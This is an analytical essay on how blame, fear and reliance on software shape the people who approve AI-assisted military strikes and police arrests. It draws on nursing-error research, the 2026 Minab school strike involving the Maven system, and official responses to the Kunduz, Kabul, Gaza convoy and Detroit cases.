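*Radiologist burnout*, in discussing the stress that AI's false alarms can cause, reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A radiologist who is right to dismiss most of these findings still leaves a record of disagreeing with the AI, and a finding she dismissed could later turn out to be a tumour. The article cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Targeting software that logs every recommendation would create a similar record of refusals. A log of what the approver saw could also protect her, if investigators used it to establish what she could reasonably have known.

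### Passing the decision up

An approver who fears both mistakes can also let someone else decide. Suppose we score how bad each outcome is for her, with 5 for a wrongful approval, 2 for a wrongful rejection, and 0.5 for being a nuisance by referring a target to a superior. She will then refer every target that she thinks is between 10% and 75% likely to be invalid. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, she would refer 150. If a wrongful approval scored only 0.5, she would have no reason to refer any.

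Some of these referrals would be sensible, because a senior officer may know about an operation the analyst doesn't, or may have the authority to wait another day. But commanders have little means of redoing an analysis, and each extra referral leaves them less time for the others. The commander and the staff may also each rely on the other to check the target.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest that the more chance affects results, the more tempted a government may be to push blame for mistakes down to its intelligence agencies, and through them to individual analysts. They reason from economic theory and offer no data on how often this happens. Approvers who expect to be blamed in this way have more reason to get a superior to sign off on the decision first.

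### What nurses did when mistakes counted against them

The best-known evidence on silence about mistakes comes from hospital wards. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight nursing units in two American teaching hospitals, expecting the better-led units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards daily and collecting confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors or near-errors per 1,000 patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

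The units with better-rated managers had more errors on record. Error rates had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were. She concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors.

Her most persuasive evidence comes from how the investigators learned of each error. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because someone had reported them voluntarily, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that also appeared in the charts. If good managers had caused more mistakes, the errors in the charts should have shown a similar pattern.

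A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse in one of the stricter units said she was treated like a naughty two-year-old.

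Edmondson's sample of eight units is very small. The survey item most directly about blame, whether a mistake in the unit "is held against you", had a weaker link with error rates that was not statistically significant. Edmondson also says she could not separate the errors people made from those that came to light. Her study can therefore show that open units are more likely to record the mistakes they make, but not that they are safer.

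Later work fits her interpretation. In *A study of error reporting by nurses*, Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and linked speaking up to inclusive leaders and to *psychological safety*, the shared belief that one can raise a problem or admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished. The study relied on self-reports, so it broadens the evidence more than it strengthens it.

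A targeting cell's clean record is hard to interpret, because when nobody reports doubts or errors, the cell may be excellent or its members may be afraid of the officer in charge. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. Two shifts in the same operations room, using the same software under the same rules, could therefore differ widely in what they are willing to write down.

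A nurse can often see that a patient has had the wrong drug and can sometimes still correct the error, whereas an approver may have only a suspicion, and after the strike it may be too late to correct a mistake. Raising a suspicion before the strike is probably harder than admitting a known error, because it may needlessly delay an urgent attack.

### Does fear of punishment keep people careful?

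People who could kill by mistake may be careless if they do not fear the consequences. The Lavender officers did not sound afraid of punishment for a wrongful approval, and by their account the army had authorised their short checks. In the first model, W was close to zero, and raising it would probably have saved lives. The students in the accountability experiments also did better when they had to answer for their work.

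Punishing failure to check deters carelessness more directly than punishing bad results. In the second model, the penalty for a wrongful approval is 1 whether the approver never checked or checked honestly and found nothing. If the penalty for an unchecked wrongful approval were more than 3, even an approver who can't refuse would be safer checking. But as long as she can't refuse, the strikes would still go ahead, so the penalty would improve the records without reducing the deaths.

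Organisations can also enforce strict rules while tolerating honest errors. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* reports that Hannes Leroy and his colleagues followed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. Leroy says earlier research shows that a climate of safety requires both putting safety protocols first and responding constructively to errors, even though the two can conflict. A head nurse can insist that everyone double-checks a dose and still thank anyone who admits getting one wrong. Protected reporting systems try to do something similar for whole professions.

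A doubt that an approver wrote down is easier to find than proof that she failed to check. Software could help show whether she checked by recording which images and intercepts she opened, and for how long. However, Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous to their superiors. An approver who opens every file for two seconds has a complete log but may still have missed important details.

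## What does the Minab school strike show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century. The approval was wrongful even if nobody involved knew about the school, because they could have found out from commercial satellite images.

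The strike shows how many people can work on a target without anyone checking whether the record behind it is still accurate. It offers much less evidence about stress, because nobody has published an account of how the people who approved the target felt at the time or afterwards.

Unlike the participants in the experiments, these were real approvers, but almost everything the public knows about their work comes second-hand from unnamed officials. Some had worked directly on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times republished, but they said there were limits on what they could share. Others spoke to CNN, whose reports other outlets repeated. The two groups may overlap, so agreement between them isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

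Reports differ on the number of deaths and missiles. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 dead and at least three missiles, while Bloomberg counts two. The same article cites a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. These differences don't change the account of how the school became a target.

### An old record and a note in the wrong system

The building had once been part of a military site. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground were visible in satellite images. The US military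 still classified the site in its records as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Bloomberg's sources say at least one analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. One of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool also picked up the changes, but those findings never reached the database either. These could be two accounts of the same failure or two separate failures.

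The analyst put an awkward observation in writing, which a frightened analyst might not have done. It made no difference because the people who later approved the target were apparently looking at a different system. An organisation that wants its staff to record doubts therefore also has to make sure that decision-makers see them.

The note went unused for more than six years, and for most of that time there was no war against Iran to prepare for, so haste can't explain this part of the failure. Haste is more relevant to why nobody caught the old classification at the end.

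### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry said that this order left less time to finalise targets. Planners at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

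In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how the targets fit the operation's objectives. The officials said that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The school site still had to go through later stages of review, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone looked at it before approving it. The officials haven't said how long anyone spent on it, and the time can't be calculated from the strike rate of about 42 an hour, because planners had chosen targets before the first missile flew.

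Those later stages should have offered several more chances to find the mistake. As a hypothetical example, if six groups of staff, from intelligence analysts to launch crews, each had an even chance of noticing that a target was a school and checked independently, the error would get past all of them less than 2% of the time. But if all six relied on the same database entry, an error in that entry could get past them all together. A seventh reviewer who read the same entry would hardly help, but one person with a recent satellite image might have caught the mistake.

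Three of CNN's sources gave a harsher account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officials ignored them for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began.

If that is right, some of the people in charge knew they were relying on old records, even if they didn't know that one of them was for a school. They would have been in a similar position to the Lavender officers, who knew their list contained errors but not which entries were wrong. The main problem would then have been a decision to accept the risk, which better software or more alert analysts might not have changed.

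### The check that nobody performed

Bloomberg's sources said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, so they may have assumed that it compares them and warns users when they conflict.

A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data it puts into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

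On this account, the contract made the government responsible for checking whether the data was current, but some of the government's own staff thought the software was doing it. An analyst who saw no warning for the Minab site could have concluded that the record was sound, when the software may never have tested it. In this less obvious form of automation bias, people who are neither lazy nor frightened can do their own tasks properly and still omit a check because they believe someone else, or the software, is responsible for it.

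Palantir's reply may be accurate about the contract. But the company employs several former senior military officials, including some at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa who keep the software running inside secure military systems. With Palantir's staff that close to the users, somebody on either side might have discovered the misunderstanding. However, Bloomberg's account doesn't show that anyone at Palantir knew what Centcom's staff expected, and the military was presumably mainly responsible for training them.

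This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the platform kept warning people to re-verify old intelligence, it is unclear why staff would fail to notice that the Minab record was out of date. The platform with the warnings may not have been Maven. The warnings may instead have covered old records in general, while staff expected Maven to identify the ones that were wrong. Senior officials may also have seen warnings that junior staff didn't. The remedy depends on the explanation. New software could add a missing alert, but if people ignored an alert, someone needs the authority to block the strike until an analyst has rechecked the target.

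People within the military seem to have first blamed human error. One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, and that "it was obviously old info". Bloomberg's later account adds over-reliance on AI as a factor but doesn't contradict this. People had classified the site as a barracks years earlier, and Maven apparently carried that classification quickly into a list of targets rather than making the error itself. The published accounts don't establish whether the AI ranked the site or people picked it out with Maven's help, so the strike is weaker evidence about AI target recommendations than headlines about AI suggest.

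After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging and suggests that at least part of the missing check was technically possible, but the source did not say how many errors the features catch or miss.

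Staff now have better reason to expect Maven to warn them, so they may check even less when it doesn't. The Pentagon and Palantir could reduce that risk by telling users exactly which sources the software compares and how old a record must be to trigger an alert. The new features would also have helped little in February if, as CNN's sources claim, senior officials were ignoring the warnings they already had.

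### The missing civilian-harm review

A civilian-harm team might have examined the site for risks to civilians. These specialists map where civilians live and gather, assess whether any are likely to be present, and develop less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. That decision would have kept even a team of ten from checking the target.

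Reviewing every target would have been difficult even for a full team. If each review took an hour (an invented figure), ten people would need two and a half working weeks to get through 1,000 targets, and one person would need about six months. A full team would probably have had to concentrate on the riskiest sites, and the school might not have been among them, since the database listed it as military.

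The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether these checks would have raised questions about Minab. Someone who mapped the civilian surroundings from recent images would have had a good chance of seeing the football pitch, but might not have looked if they had started with the database. The cuts removed a possible safeguard, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the strike.

### What the UN mission found, and what the White House disputes

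The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is the main named source to find the United States at fault. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike, along with another US attack the same day, amounted to a war crime. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

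The finding on verification seems well supported, because images on public sale showed the change of use years before the strike. The conclusion that the failure went beyond negligence depends more on what particular people knew. That conclusion would be stronger if Pentagon records confirmed CNN's account of the ignored warnings. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first suggested that it was Iran's fault, and said on 14 July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. These statements are hard to reconcile with the accounts of the officials, who say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Earlier news reports also described a preliminary internal review that reached much the same conclusion by early March.

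### An investigation without a published report

Centcom assessed the damage within a week. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation, which began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN in July, says a general from outside Centcom led the inquiry and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Centcom received the findings in April. One official attributed the later delay to a need to look further into the causes, which included layers of mistakes going back years.

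Sources told CNN that Centcom had "locked down" the information from the interviews so that only a few officers could see it, although it might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. If so, an analyst working on the next target list might not have known which old habits had failed. The changes to Maven show that some lessons were shared, but staff can't learn from software changes alone why they had misunderstood the system.

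As of early July, military leaders also hadn't ordered the usual wider review by analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. One CNN source said that this review couldn't run alongside the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined Trump's claims about them. The agency's director lost his job afterwards. The second explanation would be a clear example of an organisation avoiding knowledge that could embarrass it, but it rests on a single unnamed source.

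Members of Congress have tried several ways of getting the report. In June, senators added a provision to the annual defence policy bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over certain information (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). That information includes the Minab investigation (ABC News, 2026, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

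By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, but had not made a final decision on timing. Officially, the investigation was continuing. Hegseth repeated this on 20 October in an exchange that the journalist Rupar (2026) transcribed, adding that "when it's time to release it, we will".

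The dispute over whether the inquiry is finished matters because the House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. If the Pentagon can keep calling the investigation unfinished, the 30 days never start. The Senate's threat to withhold travel money may be cruder, but it would penalise delay. Negotiators had not settled the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

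The elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and they plan to investigate Hegseth and the war, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. On 10 November the outgoing House blocked articles of impeachment against him for now by voting 211 to 204 to send them to a committee. Thomas Massie, the Republican who sponsored the articles, accuses Hegseth of dismantling a system meant to minimise civilian casualties, and mentions Minab, in Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. Most of the other charges concerned the legality of the war and other military operations, so the vote wasn't a judgement on the strike.

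Neither the report nor any disciplinary action over Minab appears to have become public by early December. The Army finished a separate review of an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the school strike, and gave it to the soldiers' families. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes nearly 400 heavily redacted pages. The readable parts recommend no discipline and conflict with some sworn statements by soldiers. A published Minab report could have similar gaps, especially about who saw which warning.

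### What is known about the people involved

Investigators have interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but what they said remains secret. The press accounts don't name the people who approved the target, describe anyone's mental health, or report whether those involved still do the same work. Some may have learned of the deaths within hours. People in other jobs have felt lasting guilt after such news, but it would be wrong to assume that those involved in the strike responded the same way.

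There is also no evidence that fear of blame kept anyone quiet before the strike. The analyst who noticed the changes wrote them down, and officials attribute the later failures to urgency, old data, staff cuts and misplaced trust in software. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg asked for anonymity because the matter was sensitive, but that doesn't show that approvers had been afraid to object.

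So far, public blame has fallen mainly on Hegseth, the Pentagon and, to a lesser extent, Palantir. That doesn't fit Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the decision is blamed for the system's failures. It may be too early to tell, because outsiders don't yet know who that person was. If the report names a junior analyst but barely mentions the disconnected databases and the order to hit 1,000 targets in a day, her idea would fit much better.

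## What have organisations done after wrongful strikes and arrests?

The Pentagon has not yet published its Minab report, but the official responses to several other mistakes are on record. They range from punishing 16 people to punishing nobody. The public record doesn't show which responses improved later decisions, and it says almost nothing about how the people involved fared.

US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and a family in Kabul in 2021, and Israeli forces struck an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024. Detroit settled a lawsuit in 2024 over the arrest of an innocent man. Only the Detroit case clearly began with an AI recommendation, so the three strikes are evidence about how armed forces treat people who approve strikes, whether or not AI was involved.

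| | Kunduz | Kabul | Gaza convoy | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did the inquiry examine? | More than 65 witnesses, at every level of command | 29 people, under oath | Officers in the chain of command | Police conduct, through a lawsuit |
| Who received punishment? | 16 people, none of them criminally | Nobody | Two dismissed, three reprimanded | Nobody, under the settlement |
| What became public? | A redacted report | A short summary | A summary of findings | The full terms |
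| What changed? | Training, and no-strike data on aircraft | A Pentagon-wide programme followed | Plans for better vehicle markings | Binding rules on arrests and line-ups |
| What effect did this have on staff and later errors? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Sixteen sanctions after Kunduz

At 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship opened fire on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew mistook it for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says MSF staff began alerting American officials at 2:19. Their warning passed through several levels of command, and the firing stopped at about 2:38. MSF says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff.

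MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list. As with the analyst's note about Minab, the people making the decision weren't using the system that held the information.

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation into the hospital attack. According to CENTCOM (2016), they found human errors made worse by process and equipment failures, and fatigue and a high pace of operations also contributed. The investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer lost his command, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. Officials told the newspaper that the 16 included a two-star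 general, so the sanctions reached well above the gunship's crew.

No US military personnel faced criminal charges for the hospital bombing in Afghanistan. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. But Centcom said that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the idea that war crimes require intent "flatly wrong", according to Courthouse News. BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing* reported that MSF considered the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction and deaths. Centcom defended the punishments by citing the equipment failures and the lack of intent, and noted that a reprimand can keep an officer from being promoted or lead to removal from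 the service.

The military released U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) nearly seven months after the strike, with the names removed. MSF had received a two-hour oral briefing the day before.

By then, US forces had retrained more than 9,000 personnel on the rules of engagement and Campbell's guidance. They had also begun loading the no-strike database into aircraft systems before take-off. The second change seems more promising because it fixes a specific fault that contributed to the strike, whereas a well-trained crew without the database could still make the same mistake. The published record doesn't show whether either change has prevented such a mistake.

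### No punishment after Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family. The advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict lists seven children among the dead, three of them aged two or three. US Central Command at first said it had removed an imminent threat from the local branch of Islamic State, but its commander, General Frank McKenzie, admitted the mistake on 17 September (JURIST, *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors*, 2021).

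Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the investigation. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. US personnel had watched Ahmadi's car for eight hours. If they already believed he was a bomber, watching him longer may only have given them more innocent actions to misinterpret.

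Said, who investigated the Kabul drone strike for the Pentagon, found no violation of the law of war and told reporters that the problem was an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked two senior commanders to review the findings. They recommended no discipline, and Austin agreed, according to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021). His spokesman, John Kirby, said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", as Inquirer News' *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports.

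Many people had also contributed to the Kunduz strike, and none of them had meant to hit a hospital, yet 16 received sanctions. The clearest difference in the official findings is that Campbell thought some people had broken the rules of engagement, while Said found no violation of law. Outsiders can't judge whether that difference was justified, because Said's full report is classified and The Intercept (2021) describes a one-page summary that leaves out the specific intelligence behind the strike. An approver could draw opposite conclusions from the two cases about how the military would treat an honest mistake.

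### Dismissals within four days in Gaza

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars carrying workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in central Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military.

In a statement on 5 April, the military said its forces had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks and then mistaken the people in the cars for Hamas fighters and a bag for a weapon. The military called the strikes a serious violation of its orders and procedures. It dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and formally reprimanded three senior commanders, including the head of Southern Command.

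The officers therefore learned of their punishment within days, whereas the Kunduz sanctions took months. But four days is very little time to find out why details of an approved journey had not reached the people who needed them. World Central Kitchen demanded an independent investigation, arguing that the military could not credibly investigate its own failure. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. His report in August 2024 broadly supported the Israeli findings. He concluded that the strikes weren't deliberate and resulted from mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and serious failures to follow procedure.

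The military also said drone operators couldn't see the charity's roof markings at night, and it planned to use markings visible to thermal cameras. In November 2024, another Israeli strike killed workers for the same charity. Israel said its target was one of the workers, whom it accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. Israel did not describe this strike as a mistaken identification, so it is poor evidence of whether the new measures work.

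The convoy strike drew worldwide attention, and six of the seven dead were foreign nationals. An officer who makes a similar mistake about a Palestinian family may have less reason to expect an inquiry or a punishment.

### New police rules in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search on an image from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. A detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

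The line-up only appeared to be an independent check on the software. The software had searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person who had only seen the same video was quite likely to agree with the software's match.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The settlement bars police from arresting anyone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a line-up held after a match without independent evidence against the suspect. It also requires officer training and an audit of past cases in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years. None of the military responses gave outsiders a comparable way to enforce the promised changes.

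In February 2023, after Williams's arrest but before the settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she didn't commit, following another false match. The police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. Some of that blame was probably fair, since officers chose how to use the match and had more control than the human in Elish's moral crumple zone. But if the department had treated Williams's arrest mainly as one detective's fault, it would have had little reason to change how other detectives used matches. No published figures appear to show whether wrongful arrests have become rarer since the settlement.

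### The civilian-harm programme

In January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike, Austin ordered a plan to improve how the Pentagon prevents and responds to civilian harm. The plan, which he released that August, set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. The main account of what happened to the plan is a May 2026 review by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026). "DoW" stands for Department of War, the Department of Defense's secondary name since September 2025.

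Several parts of the plan would have helped approvers. Red teams would challenge target identifications by looking for other explanations of the evidence. Personnel would learn about cognitive biases, and analysts across the services would use the same terms to say how certain they were. A shared database would record incidents of civilian harm and the lessons from them, so analysts could look up how earlier strikes had gone wrong.

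By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, although an appendix to the review lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The Army had restarted a red-team school, and the command that runs secret special operations had begun requiring bias training before deployments.

The programme already had serious problems, though. The committee in charge took until December 2024 to establish which offices were responsible for which actions, and it relied on them to report their own progress. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found in March 2024 that some officials didn't know what would count as an improvement. It recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measures, but the Pentagon disagreed. Without such measures, supporters of the programme would have struggled to prove that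 it was saving lives.

By the Pentagon's own count, its operations killed no civilians in 2022 (Marine Corps Times, 2024). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's plan to reduce civilian harm can have contributed little to that result, because he released it only in August of that year and US forces had already left Afghanistan in 2021.

In February 2025, under the new Trump administration, senior Pentagon and Army officials proposed closing or drastically shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gave commands expert help. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

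Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but much of the military had acted as if he had. One command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for the database and red-team instructors. According to the Los Angeles Times, several teams lost about 90% of their combined staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, none of whom reviewed the Minab school before the strike.

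The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Military officials told the reviewers that the cuts endanger US troops and their missions, partly because strikes on misidentified targets waste munitions.

The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. He replied that the centre still had full-time staff, that the Pentagon had appointed the responsible official required by law, and that its policy should reflect the priorities of its current leaders. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy.

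Some critics think the inspector general was too mild. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership that it was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Just Security interprets the review as showing that the Pentagon is already breaking the law, and notes concerns about the new inspector general's political independence. The centre's former chief of harm assessments calls the review a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026).

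That seems too harsh for a review that documents the lost staff, the abandoned database and the refusal to plan for compliance. But the review was finished in September 2025, five months before the war on Iran began, so it could not cover how the reduced programme performed in a major air campaign.

### Hegseth's changes to investigations and records

On 30 September 2025, Hegseth told hundreds of senior officers that he was ending a "zero-defect command culture". He said officers who fear any mistake "execute not to lose, instead of to win", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*. He called a blemish-free record "the worst of all incentives", according to Air University.

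Fear of blame can make approvers overcautious or secretive. An officer who admits an honest error should still have some prospect of a career.

Hegseth signed 11 memos to accompany the speech, which appear together in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). One memo orders changes to administrative investigations, including those by inspectors general. Staff must decide within seven working days whether a complaint is credible, and then either close it or open an investigation. They must treat complaints filed more than a year after the event as non-credible unless there is compelling new evidence. Commanders must finish the investigations they order within 30 days. In most cases, an open investigation alone should no longer block a promotion.

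Another memo orders a revision of the rules on *adverse information*, the findings of misconduct or poor performance that promotion boards see. Such information must be more likely true than not. Boards should generally ignore it after ten years, and the same finding should not repeatedly count against someone's promotion unless the law requires it. ABC News (2025) quotes Hegseth as saying that leaders should not carry "forgivable, earnest or minor infractions" forever.

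Current and former officials fear that wrongdoing could now go unreported or unexamined, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). Advocates for service members make a similar argument in AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*. AP also says Hegseth ordered the inspector general to identify everyone who complains, but the memo on investigations contains no such order. A separate memo replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones in the system for complaints about discrimination and harassment. The memo on investigations does require the services to keep records on people who repeatedly file complaints without credible evidence, and it warns that false statements can bring punishment. It also requires the services to protect whistleblowers, but an analyst who is unsure about a suspicion may still remember the warning better.

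Neither the memo on investigations nor the one on adverse information mentions air strikes or civilian harm, so their effect on inquiries into wrongful approvals is uncertain. If the 30-day limit applied, it could force investigators to finish before they had traced the causes. Said's investigation of a single strike in Kabul took about six weeks, and the Minab investigation had to deal with mistakes going back years. The one-year rule might be a bigger obstacle, because strike personnel may learn of a mistake, or become willing to talk about it, long after the strike.

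The new rules could help an approver who has made an honest mistake, since one reprimand would be less likely to end a career. They do less for a colleague who wants to report that the targeting process is unsafe. A *just culture* would protect both of them while still punishing recklessness. It is too early to say how investigators are applying the rules, and no published data link them to any change in targeting decisions.

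### What happened to the people involved

None of the four official responses included a public account of how the people responsible coped afterwards, though some of those punished over Kunduz were still serving in overseas or sensitive units. This was part of Centcom's reason for withholding the names of those it punished.

Journalists have found out more about other strike personnel. In December 2021, the New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that chose targets for strikes on Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. Fewer than 20 people worked in it at a time, in shifts around the clock. Former military and intelligence personnel told the newspaper that the cell got around rules for protecting civilians, often by classing strikes as self-defence. Some drone crews refused to fire at targets they thought questionable.

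Philipps (2025) reports in *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* that among people who worked for a secret task force in Syria and Iraq, apparently the one that Talon Anvil belonged to, some wept, some turned to drugs and many left the career field as soon as their assignments ended. He doesn't give numbers, so it's unclear how common these reactions were.

Bennet Miller, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, told Philipps that his team had followed an Afghan man whom the command requesting the mission had described as a top Taliban financier. They watched the man eat with his family and play with his children, and then received the order to kill him. A week later, the financier's name was back on the strike list, and Miller realized that they had killed the wrong person. He said similar mistakes happened twice more. Miller became suicidal, went into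 hospital in 2019 and left the Air Force on medical grounds.

Kevin Larson, an Air Force drone pilot, flew 650 combat missions between 2013 and 2018 and launched at least 188 air strikes, according to an April 2022 New York Times article. The Air Force later prosecuted him for drug offences, and he killed himself in January 2020 after a court-martial convicted him. Colleagues and family linked his decline to his work, but he was also facing prison and the loss of his career, and nobody can now separate the effects of these pressures from those of the strikes. The Times also reported that drone crews seldom got the recovery periods and mental health screening that deployed troops received, because the Air Force did not count them as deployed.

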